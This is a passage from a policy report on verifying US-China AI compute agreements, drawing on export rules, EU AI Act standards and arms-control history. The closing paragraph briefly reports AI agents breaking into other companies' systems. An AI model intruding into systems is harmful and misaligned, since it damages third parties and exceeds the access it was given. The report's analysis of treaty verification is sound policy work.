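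At the average speed assumed for the example rule, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, but only about 39 days for one of 10^24, the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training. For a single site, the regulation is thus much stricter than the example rule. But TPP measures speed, not total work, so a company that stays just below the limit can train for as long as it likes. It might also rent from several unlinked data centres. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are added up as key issues on which companies should consider commenting.

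The limit will become outdated as chips get faster and training methods improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the limit, and 76 chips would be enough if each were ten times as fast as an H100. Nvidia already sells racks of 72 chips. If the limit stays the same, Commerce will eventually have to process licences for customers who rent little more than a rack, and data centre operators will ask for a higher limit. Better training methods, however, will be an argument for lowering it.

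Commerce can change the number without asking Congress. It issued the regulation as an interim final rule that took effect on publication on 19 November, so companies had to comply before they could comment. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February, to get a licence. The regulation also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and officials can add more countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explain.

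This speed has drawbacks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out an apparent contradiction. The regulation exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but its introduction states that data centres serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption exists before relying on it.

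The legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also supported a separate bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A company that loses business could argue in court that Commerce has exceeded its legal authority. Congress may strengthen Commerce's position, since another bill in the defence package also covers remote access.

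A regulation does not always reflect the judgement of the agency that issues it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A foreign negotiator would want to know whether the officials in the negotiation had the authority to keep such a rule in place.

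The same regulation shows how easily a later administration can undo an earlier one's rules. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and this regulation formally repealed it. The Diffusion Rule had restricted exports of the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in the example rule. If the United States implemented an agreement with China only through regulations of this kind, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the agreement would survive an election.

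### The European standards that were not ready

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties in the main text and lists in annexes the uses of AI it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It leaves much of the technical content to standards. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't give a figure for any of them.

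Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for supplying this detail. Most of the experts on their committees come from companies, and the rest come from universities, public bodies and civil society. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding duty. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

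In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked the two bodies to write standards by the end of April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The bodies missed the deadline. Their first draft for public consultation, on how companies should manage quality, came out in October 2025. At that point they hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to meet them without knowing how authorities would measure compliance.

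In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted the duties to start a set period after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by final dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates for everyone. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

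The Commission's first idea would have avoided imposing a duty that nobody knew how to meet, but it would also have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates give them a reason to finish, though politicians have already moved the dates once and may do so again. As a further safeguard, the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late or inadequate. A treaty secretariat would need a similar power to prevent a party from holding up the whole agreement by sending obstructive experts to the committee that writes the manual.

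Part of the delay probably comes from asking engineers to decide political questions, such as how often a system that screens job applicants may wrongly reject someone. If legislators had set even a rough target, the committees could have concentrated on how to measure the error rate.

For the largest models, the legislators did choose a number, and they made it easier to change than the text around it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. As training methods improve, the Commission can amend this threshold without a new law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

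### Sorting the details of the example rule

Negotiators could divide the example rule in the following way.

| Detail | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare large runs and accept monitoring | Main text | It is the bargain itself |
| Exempt sites and limits on inspectors' access | Annex without the quick procedure | A change could expose a state's secrets |
| The 10^26 threshold, what counts as one run, length of notice | Annex | They age, but a change alters what each state must reveal |
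| 90 per cent chance of detection within 14 days | Annex | Governments chose the risk, and may have to revise it |
| List of covered chips | Annex, on the secretariat's proposal | Manufacturers release new chips every year |
| Number of random checks, assumed chip efficiency, longest delay in a location check | Manual | Engineers can calculate or measure them |

The last row needs some protection too. The secretariat could reduce its random checks from 230 to 22 by assuming that a cheat would use 10 per cent of a country's chips instead of 1 per cent. This would look like a technical correction, but it would make slow, small runs much harder to find. The annex should therefore state the smallest misuse the checks must detect, and the secretariat should send both governments its calculation whenever it changes the manual. Either government could then have, say, 30 days to move a disputed change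 up to the annex.

The parties also have to decide what happens when they can't agree. In an agreement between two states, either can block a change to the annex, so an ageing threshold stays in place. They could change that default by writing into the main text that the threshold halves every January unless both states vote to keep it. A state that wanted a looser rule would then have to persuade the other, instead of just refusing to discuss a change.

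An automatic schedule could lower the threshold too quickly, because nobody knows how fast training methods will improve. After five years the threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, which ten thousand chips at 40 per cent of full speed could complete in nine days. If methods had improved more slowly than expected, the secretariat would receive declarations about models that nobody was worried about. The parties could limit this risk by setting a floor, for example 10^25 operations, below which the threshold could not fall without a new decision by both governments.

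## Putting engineers and negotiators on one team

In the last hours of a negotiation, diplomats may trade a number such as the 10^25 floor for something unrelated to compute, so someone who understands the number's effect has to be within reach. Governments have four main ways to arrange this, and they often combine them.

| Arrangement | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts inside the delegation | Answering a proposal the same day, catching a bad number before it enters the text | The chief negotiator ignores them, or they start defending the delegation's position |
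| A parallel technical track, where experts from both sides meet separately | Working through a problem before anyone has to make a concession | Experts without instructions make political choices themselves, as in 1958 |
| A standing advisory group | Keeping knowledge when governments change, noticing new technology | It knows only what states tell it |
| Unofficial talks between experts | Trying out ideas that no official could propose | Nobody has to act on the results |

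The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. In 2013, five years before a Novichok agent was used in the Salisbury poisonings, the board reported that it had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed. Some governments almost certainly knew more than they had told the board.

Diplomats call unofficial talks "Track II". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official, explains that these talks let experts look for overlapping policies while governments keep "total deniability". Officials also have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each detail. Participants in Track II talks can be more varied too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a team that combined expertise in philosophy, engineering and national security for a trip to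 Beijing to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

### Moniz and Salehi

In February 2015 the talks on Iran's nuclear programme were stuck on technical questions. Iran brought in Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, and the United States sent its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, as his counterpart. Moniz was a physicist who had taught at MIT, where Salehi had earned his doctorate in nuclear engineering. Moniz also sat in the cabinet, and Salehi was a vice-president and former foreign minister, so each could make an offer and expect his government to take it seriously.

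President Obama's administration had already chosen the standard of adequacy. If Iran broke the agreement, it should need at least a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Moniz and Salehi had to find a programme that met this standard and that Iran could accept. A simplified version of the calculation is:

time needed = enrichment work ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly work per centrifuge)

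Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. One bomb takes about 5,000 units if Iran starts from natural uranium, and its basic centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units a year. The 19,000 or so centrifuges that Iran had installed would need three and a half months. The 5,060 that the final agreement allowed to enrich uranium would need about thirteen months. But starting from partly enriched uranium takes much less work, so the two men had to settle the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile together. Iran accepted a limit of 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The two men also worked out what could stay at Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, and how to redesign the Arak reactor so that it would make far less plutonium.

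Moniz could send each proposal to the laboratories his department ran. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that scientists at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had used centrifuges surrendered by Libya, along with newer ones, to estimate how fast Iran could produce enough material for a bomb under different terms. Argonne, near Chicago, worked on the reactor. The American negotiators could therefore judge Iranian offers using estimates based on real machines.

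John Kerry, Mohammad Javad Zarif and the other powers' foreign ministers kept the political decisions: which sanctions to lift and when, how to restore them after a breach, how long the UN arms embargo would last, and how many years Iran would accept the limits.

Moniz then had to help sell Congress an agreement he had negotiated himself, which put him in an awkward position as an expert. Iran could delay access to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days. Moniz argued that inspectors would still find traces of uranium by then. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, warned that Iran could remove the evidence of small-scale work. Both could be right, since work on a bomb's other components need not involve uranium.

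While both sides kept the agreement, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the nuclear limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States in 2018. He objected mainly to the expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, none of which Moniz and Salehi could have fixed.

### The back channel in SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. Gerard Smith, the director of the US arms control agency, led the US delegation, which included military and technical experts. Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating in secret with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would limit anti-missile defences and agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Smith had learned of the secret talks only shortly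 before the announcement.

In his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980), Smith argued that this produced worse terms. His main example was submarine-launched missiles. When Dobrynin asked whether a freeze on offensive missiles should include them, Kissinger indicated that Washington could accept either answer. The Soviet side preferred to leave them out, and the Americans had to bargain to get them back in. In April 1972 Kissinger went to Moscow without the delegation and brought back a Soviet proposal that would allow the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines and the United States 710 on 44. Smith thought the Soviet figure far too generous. He also objected that Kissinger relied on Soviet interpreters, which left the Americans without a reliable record of their own.

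Kissinger argued in his defence, in *White House Years* (1979), that the delegation could not have broken the deadlock because Moscow wanted to limit only defences, the American agencies disagreed with each other, and anything Smith's team knew might leak. Dobrynin could take an offer straight to the Soviet leadership, and Kissinger could speak for Nixon. As for the submarines, the Soviet Union was building them quickly while the United States had none under construction that a freeze would stop, so even a high ceiling limited only the Soviet side for the next few years.

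The defence is convincing on the trade between defensive and offensive weapons, which was a political choice. It is weaker on the submarines, because Kissinger could have asked one trusted expert about the consequences of leaving them out before he answered Dobrynin. The Obama administration did something like this with Iran. Its talks also began in secret, in Oman, but its small team included an arms control specialist.

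The two sides finished the SALT text on the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed it, and some clauses were loosely worded. One allowed missile silos to grow by no more than "10–15 percent" of their present dimensions. Increasing only a silo's depth by 15 per cent would add 15 per cent to its volume, but increasing both depth and diameter by that much would add 52 per cent, enough for a much larger missile. In the next treaty the two governments limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, the amount gained by increasing only the diameter by 15 per cent.

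Experts on a negotiating team may not be able to speak freely, even with their own colleagues. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), his history of the SALT talks, John Newhouse describes how General Nikolai Ogarkov privately asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, because the diplomats on Ogarkov's team were not supposed to know about the weapons they were negotiating over.

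### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held no more for over two years, a gap Xiao (2026) complained about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its North America and Oceania department, although its arms control department handles AI.

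Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic concern and soon turned to US export controls. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation for the two sides arriving with different agendas.

Analysts fault the choice of participants in the US-China channel, but they disagree about the American team. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that American technical experts were mismatched with Chinese political officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not last because both sides sent generalists. The same two officials led the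 American team in both accounts, so the analysts evidently mean different things by "technical".

Political interest explains more of the result. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to restrict a technology as "a trap", and that they found the talk of losing control of AI rather abstract. A foreign ministry that expects a trap will send people who know the United States, so the choice of delegates was partly a result of the disagreement. Beijing could have brought engineers, since the ministry already relies on experts at Tsinghua University. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as its officials suggested. If he is right, the Chinese side had even more reason to avoid the subject.

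Six months later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both already wanted this and did not need a better technical team to agree on it. Unofficial experts may have helped. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on this point among the results of its talks with Tsinghua. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the same talks with helping to prepare for the Geneva meeting, though that preparation evidently did not cover the agenda.

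Staffing would matter much more for the example rule than for a statement of principle, which needs no measurements. Under the rule, delegates would have to agree on what counts as one run and how many chips a site may keep unmonitored. MacCarthy and Schonander advise each side to pair senior officials with experts in the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026, though they want the two sides to exchange best practices rather than negotiate.

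It is hard to find someone with Moniz's combination of technical expertise and authority for such a team. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other American agency, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, although several of its members do. The US Energy Department comes closest to the Iranian precedent because its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

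### The September proposal

In September 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that US and Chinese security experts were proposing AI safeguards modelled on nuclear arms control. The report was based on Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents the separate perspectives of one American and one Chinese author side by side. A diplomat should therefore not read it as a list of terms both had accepted.

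The American author, Melanie Sisson, wants to allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Their proposals overlap most clearly on nuclear command. Engineers would have to find a way to check compliance, because a victim's logs will seldom show whether a person or a program started an attack. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

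Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. An engineer on the Chinese end of the hotline would therefore need advance permission to say, for example, "this was our system and we did not order it".

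Unofficial groups can go further and agree on a text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of talks in Beijing on the digital economy, where former officials, academics and people from industry developed recommendations together. A joint text gives governments a better idea of what the other side might accept than a pair of separate essays does, but participants may leave out the points they could not agree on, which separate essays keep visible.

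### A minister's question

Policy analysts do much of the translating between engineers and negotiators. Suppose that under the example rule, the other government asks to switch off the monitoring equipment at each of its data centres for two weeks of maintenance a year. The minister asks whether their own government can accept that.

An engineer cannot answer this question, because it doesn't say what would be intolerable. The analyst goes back to the detection target and asks how many chip-days would go unobserved and how many a hidden run needs. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A country with a million chips would have 14 million unobserved chip-days in two weeks, enough for almost five such runs.

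The engineers might first suggest that the sites take turns. A site with 100,000 chips could then do 1.4 million chip-days of work unobserved, about half a training run. But someone could save the half-trained model and move it to the next site when the monitoring equipment there is off. The third site would finish the run on its first day. Taking turns therefore doesn't solve the problem, because what matters is the total unobserved work across the country. If each site went unobserved for one day a year, that total would be a million chip-days, or about a third of a run.

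The analyst can now give the minister an answer to use in the negotiations: "Two weeks is too long. One day a year at each site would let them do about a third of a secret training run, or half of one if their chips are more efficient than we think. If they need longer for repairs, we could offer spare equipment to use in the meantime." The analyst should also mention that a cheat could save the model and continue training it on every maintenance day. The minister still has to decide whether a third of a run each year is tolerable.

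Analysts on the two sides also have to understand each other. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams each wrote their own dictionary of AI terms, rather than a single shared one, so that readers could see precisely what the other side meant. Separate definitions are more useful to negotiators than a compromise definition that each side reads differently.

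### Too few people

The whole field of AI verification is small. About 40 people, from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations, met for two days in Berkeley, California, to plan tools for future AI agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, initiated the workshop. The group largely agreed on a first system to build, and the list of people it still needed was long. It included:

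- specialists in data centre networks, analog circuits, optical chips and FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can rewire after manufacture)
- cryptographers, hardware security experts and people who build machines for high-speed trading
- arms control veterans, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry
- founders, salespeople, funders and programme managers

Participants judged that mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community and essentially nobody working on verification for treaties. They were looking from outside, so they may have missed people in government. Still, China has researchers who could move into the field. Asia Society points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. It also says that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not seriously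 engaged with this community. One of the strongest candidates, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

Without such people, China could take part in a joint test only after training some, perhaps when the talks had already begun.

An international inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that the chemical weapons organisation limits most of its staff to seven years and already loses expertise as a result. Their pay figures, quoted earlier and given without a source, imply that a senior engineer in frontier AI earns between four and almost forty times as much as an inspector.

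Thirty machine-learning engineers at $1 million each would cost only $30 million a year, about the price of a thousand H100 chips. The harder problem is that an international body would have to pay each engineer several times as much as its director. It could instead borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, at the companies' expense.

### When companies supply the experts

Borrowed engineers know how training works today, which few officials do, but they may return to an employer that the agreement restricts, and this could bias their advice. Under the example rule, the bias might do the most damage in a number that looks technical. This is the share of top speed that the secretariat assumes when it checks declared jobs. Suppose a company's chips average 40 per cent, but its expert persuades the secretariat that 30 per cent is normal. A quarter of the hours the company reports for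 those jobs would then be free for other work. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 219 million chip-hours a year, enough for three hidden runs of 10^26 operations.

An expert can be biased without being dishonest. Someone who has seen only one company's inefficient software may sincerely believe that 30 per cent is the best anyone can do. Bias can also hurt competitors, for example if an engineer recommends a network tap that fits one company's data centres but would force others to rebuild theirs.

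If governments excluded everyone with a background in the industry, they would lose many of the people who understand it. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so the decision may have had more to do with politics than with conflicts of interest. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office.

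A better safeguard is to separate the people who supply information from those who choose the assumptions. Company engineers could explain their systems and suggest a figure for their chips' efficiency. The secretariat's own staff would then measure it on sample jobs and ask engineers from a competitor to challenge the result. Everyone involved would disclose who pays them and what shares they own. Engineers on loan would not work on their own company's case, and the secretariat would pay them, even if that meant the director earned less than the staff.

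## Choosing whether tools or talks come first

A government that has its engineers and diplomats in place can build tools first, negotiate first, or alternate between the two in short rounds.

If engineers go first, negotiators know what they can check before they promise anything. Engineers can also keep working through years when the politicians are barely speaking, and have something ready when a new leader or a crisis makes an agreement possible. If the politicians go first, engineers learn what the agreement will limit and how much cheating they must detect, and companies have a reason to give them access. The two governments can also agree on a promise while relations are good and work out the checks later.

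If engineers and negotiators alternate, neither group works for long on a wrong assumption. Negotiators learn what they can ask for from a test lasting a few months, and the next round of talks gives engineers a better target. Daley recommends "short, revisable cycles" for AI, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

Governments built tools first for the ban on nuclear tests and made the promise first for biological weapons.

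### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

The 1963 test ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal. Two years later, Sweden suggested that countries exchange seismic data to detect them, as *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger 1991) recounts. Experts then met occasionally in Geneva. After the July 1973 meeting, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that experts needed a continuous process with a clear political mandate. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part, tells this history.

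On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data, and the centres that would analyse the data. The conference did not ask the group whether states should ban nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan took part in the early sessions. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that it limited itself to seismology "for political reasons". The group met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people built stations and analysed data in their own countries.

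By 1978 the group had a basic design with more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Level I was short measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, which stations could send by telex over the weather services' network. Level II was mainly full recordings, which a station would send only on request. The group split the data this way because the telex lines carried 80 bits a second, while a station that records movement in three directions, 20 times a second, with 24 bits per reading, produces 1,440.

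The group then tried out its design in three worldwide tests.

| Test | Who took part | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Worldwide exchange of short measurements |
| 1991 | A similar number, with a fourth centre in Canberra | Full recordings and direct links between computers |
| 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, in 60 countries by Dahlman's count and over 50 by Console's | A single centre near Washington, with primary stations reporting continuously |

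Politics affected even this technical work. In August 1986, with Gorbachev in power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings. The Group of Scientific Experts agreed in 1987 to hold the second test, which then took four years to prepare.

When governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994, they already had a tested design. The group's third test started a year into the talks, so delegates could watch a prototype running while they wrote the treaty. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to what the group had tried. The delegates used the seismic network as a model for three others, which detect sound in the oceans, sound in the air and radioactive material. Afterwards the group's software and many of its experts moved to the treaty's new organisation in Vienna.

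The group could not tell negotiators who should decide whether to inspect a suspicious event, a question the experts of 1958 had also left open. The negotiators settled it by requiring 30 votes from an executive council of 51 states to approve an inspection.

### Why the design waited for eighteen years

Some of the time between the 1978 design and the 1996 treaty was technically useful, because a network built around telex would have been much weaker than the one states eventually adopted. But nobody was delaying the treaty to wait for faster data links.

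The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1977 and made progress in the first year. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how opponents in the US Department of Energy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then argued that the proposed verification would miss small Soviet tests. The nuclear laboratories added that they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable. President Carter reduced his proposal from a permanent ban to one of five years, then three, and agreed to allow very small explosions, but these changes satisfied nobody. Margaret Thatcher came to power in Britain wanting a new generation of nuclear missiles, the hostage crisis in Iran absorbed Carter, and Ronald Reagan's administration formally withdrew in 1982. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, so she is not a neutral historian, but a shortage of seismometers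 does not easily explain the events she describes.

That same year the Geneva conference set up a test ban committee that could discuss verification and compliance but not negotiate a treaty. This let governments discuss how to check a ban that some of them did not want. Schmalberger, who wrote his guide for diplomats during the stalemate, concluded that the verification issue could "hide a lack of political will".

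The change in the early 1990s was political. The Cold War ended, and Russia, France and the United States suspended their tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also due to expire or be renewed in 1995, and states without nuclear weapons used their votes on its renewal to press for a test ban.

Good tools did not guarantee that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would take effect. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the US Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999. The treaty was still not in force thirty years after its adoption, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). The monitoring network works anyway. When North Korea tested a small bomb in 2006, 20 stations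 detected it, although the network was only 60 per cent complete.

### Biological weapons and the missing protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Countries agreed to it quickly, but it did not restrain the most dangerous party, the Soviet Union, which joined and then secretly expanded its programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

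In September 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The mandate was a compromise, because the US government doubted that anyone could verify the convention. The experts held four two-week sessions in 1992 and 1993. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identifies 21 potential measures, ranging from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to interviews, samples and instruments that run continuously inside a plant.

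The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish prohibited from permitted work, but that some combinations would do better and that the measures could increase confidence to varying degrees. They also warned that some measures would put commercial and security secrets at risk. FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993) describes their report as a consensus report. They could agree partly because they did not say how much confidence would be enough, so supporters and sceptics could both accept the findings.

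A special conference in 1994 then created a group to negotiate a binding protocol. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible. The negotiators had no detection target and had to decide for themselves how to balance reliability against intrusiveness.

In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. Under it, states would declare certain laboratories and plants every year, inspectors would visit a limited number of them, chosen at random, and states could request an investigation of a suspected breach. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole approach. He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would endanger national security and business secrets. The other governments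 saw little point in continuing without the United States. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The parties suspended the conference for a year and never adopted the protocol.

Mahley's technical objection was partly right. A state can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in ordinary equipment within days and clean up before a visit, so the protocol would probably have missed a careful cheat. The negotiators could have strengthened it only with more intrusive visits, which would have increased drug companies' commercial objection that visitors would learn how they made their products. British officials had run practice inspections at such sites and thought managed access could protect these secrets, but the American industry kept resisting routine visits.

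Politics still seems to have decided the outcome. The technology hardly changed between 2000 and 2001, but President Clinton's officials had worked on the text for years, though without much enthusiasm, and President Bush's officials rejected it within months. Governments also disagreed about matters that better instruments would not have resolved. Iran and others wanted Western states to relax export controls on biological equipment. The United States wanted to protect its research on defences against biological weapons, some of which was secret, as The New York Times revealed that September.

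Most governments also failed to do a much easier task, which suggests that a lack of tools was not the main problem. The parties had agreed to exchange information voluntarily each year, which requires only staff and a form. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that by 1993, 58 of more than 130 parties had taken part at least once, and only 12 had taken part in all seven rounds.

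### Whether tools bring an agreement closer

The test ban gives some support to the claim that having tools available makes agreement more likely. The group's design did not persuade Reagan to negotiate, but once governments wanted a treaty, they finished it in less than three years. In the talks that began in 1958, diplomats had spent much of their time on disputes about seismology and ended with a partial ban. The biological case is weaker evidence. The experts had listed possible measures without testing them together on a large scale, and the United States could still say that the result would not work. These are only two cases, and the technologies differ greatly, so nobody can tell from them how much tools raise the chances of agreement.

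The same histories also partly support the opposite claim, that building tools lets governments postpone a commitment. Dahlman stresses that his group's work did not commit anyone to negotiate. This made it easier for governments to join, but it also let reluctant ones cite the work as progress. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. The group could have done this and still given governments an excuse to delay. But Reagan's officials would probably have refused a ban even if the group had never met, so its work may have helped excuse the delay without causing it.

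VEREX shows how to limit this risk. The parties wanted the study finished by the end of 1993 if possible, and a majority of them could then call a conference to decide what to do with it. Negotiators had a mandate a year after the experts finished. By contrast, the Group of Scientific Experts had to write reports, but governments had no deadline for acting on them.

AI verification researchers have the same disagreement about their own work. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a proven system would change leaders' decisions. Those who expected a large effect pointed out that many people who think the race is reckless still support it because they believe rivals will not stop, and that verification directly addresses this belief. Others replied that governments currently see more to gain than to lose from faster AI, and that being able to verify a limit would not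 change this by itself. Whichever side is right, another reason to start early is that if leaders do become alarmed, they may have little time, and engineers would need to have done the research already.

Some observers doubt that governments will want an agreement at all. James Lewis, an American specialist in technology and security, for now rejects arms control as a frame for AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a treaty is very unlikely. Daley concedes part of this point when he writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint".

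Their doubts are a good reason not to fit millions of devices in the hope of a treaty, but a weaker reason to stop research. If the chance of a serious political opening is 5 per cent each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one opening in ten years is about 40 per cent. At those odds, research costing a few million dollars could be worthwhile. If the yearly chance is close to zero, the money would be better spent on tools that also have a domestic use.

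AI engineers will also find it harder than seismologists did to work ahead of the politicians. The Group of Scientific Experts practised mainly on earthquakes, which are frequent and not secret. Engineers can practise using verification devices on openly published models and rented chips, but this won't show whether a Chinese or American company would allow the same devices into its most valuable data centre.

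### Five years in a fast field

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 what states could verify immediately and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Their rating for rules on computing in data centres, which include the example rule, rose from "no" to "yes". Their rating for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies rose only from "no" to "maybe", and for rules on AI-enabled weapons from "very limited" to "limited". These estimates already assume that training methods improve quickly and that companies can spread a training run over several sites.

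The five years run from the start of a serious effort. A two-server testbed and a field small enough to meet in one room hardly count as one, so the five years have yet to start. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2031.

Baker and colleagues found that the layers of verification that depend on people, such as interviews, could start much sooner than the devices. They suggest speeding up work on the devices through investment, pilot programmes and attacks by friendly testers.

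AI can change a lot in five years. In December 2021 OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and less than five years later its agents were breaking into other companies' systems. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, as assumed earlier, engineers who spent five years developing a way to detect runs of 10^26 operations would need to detect runs of about 3 × 10^24 by the time they finished.

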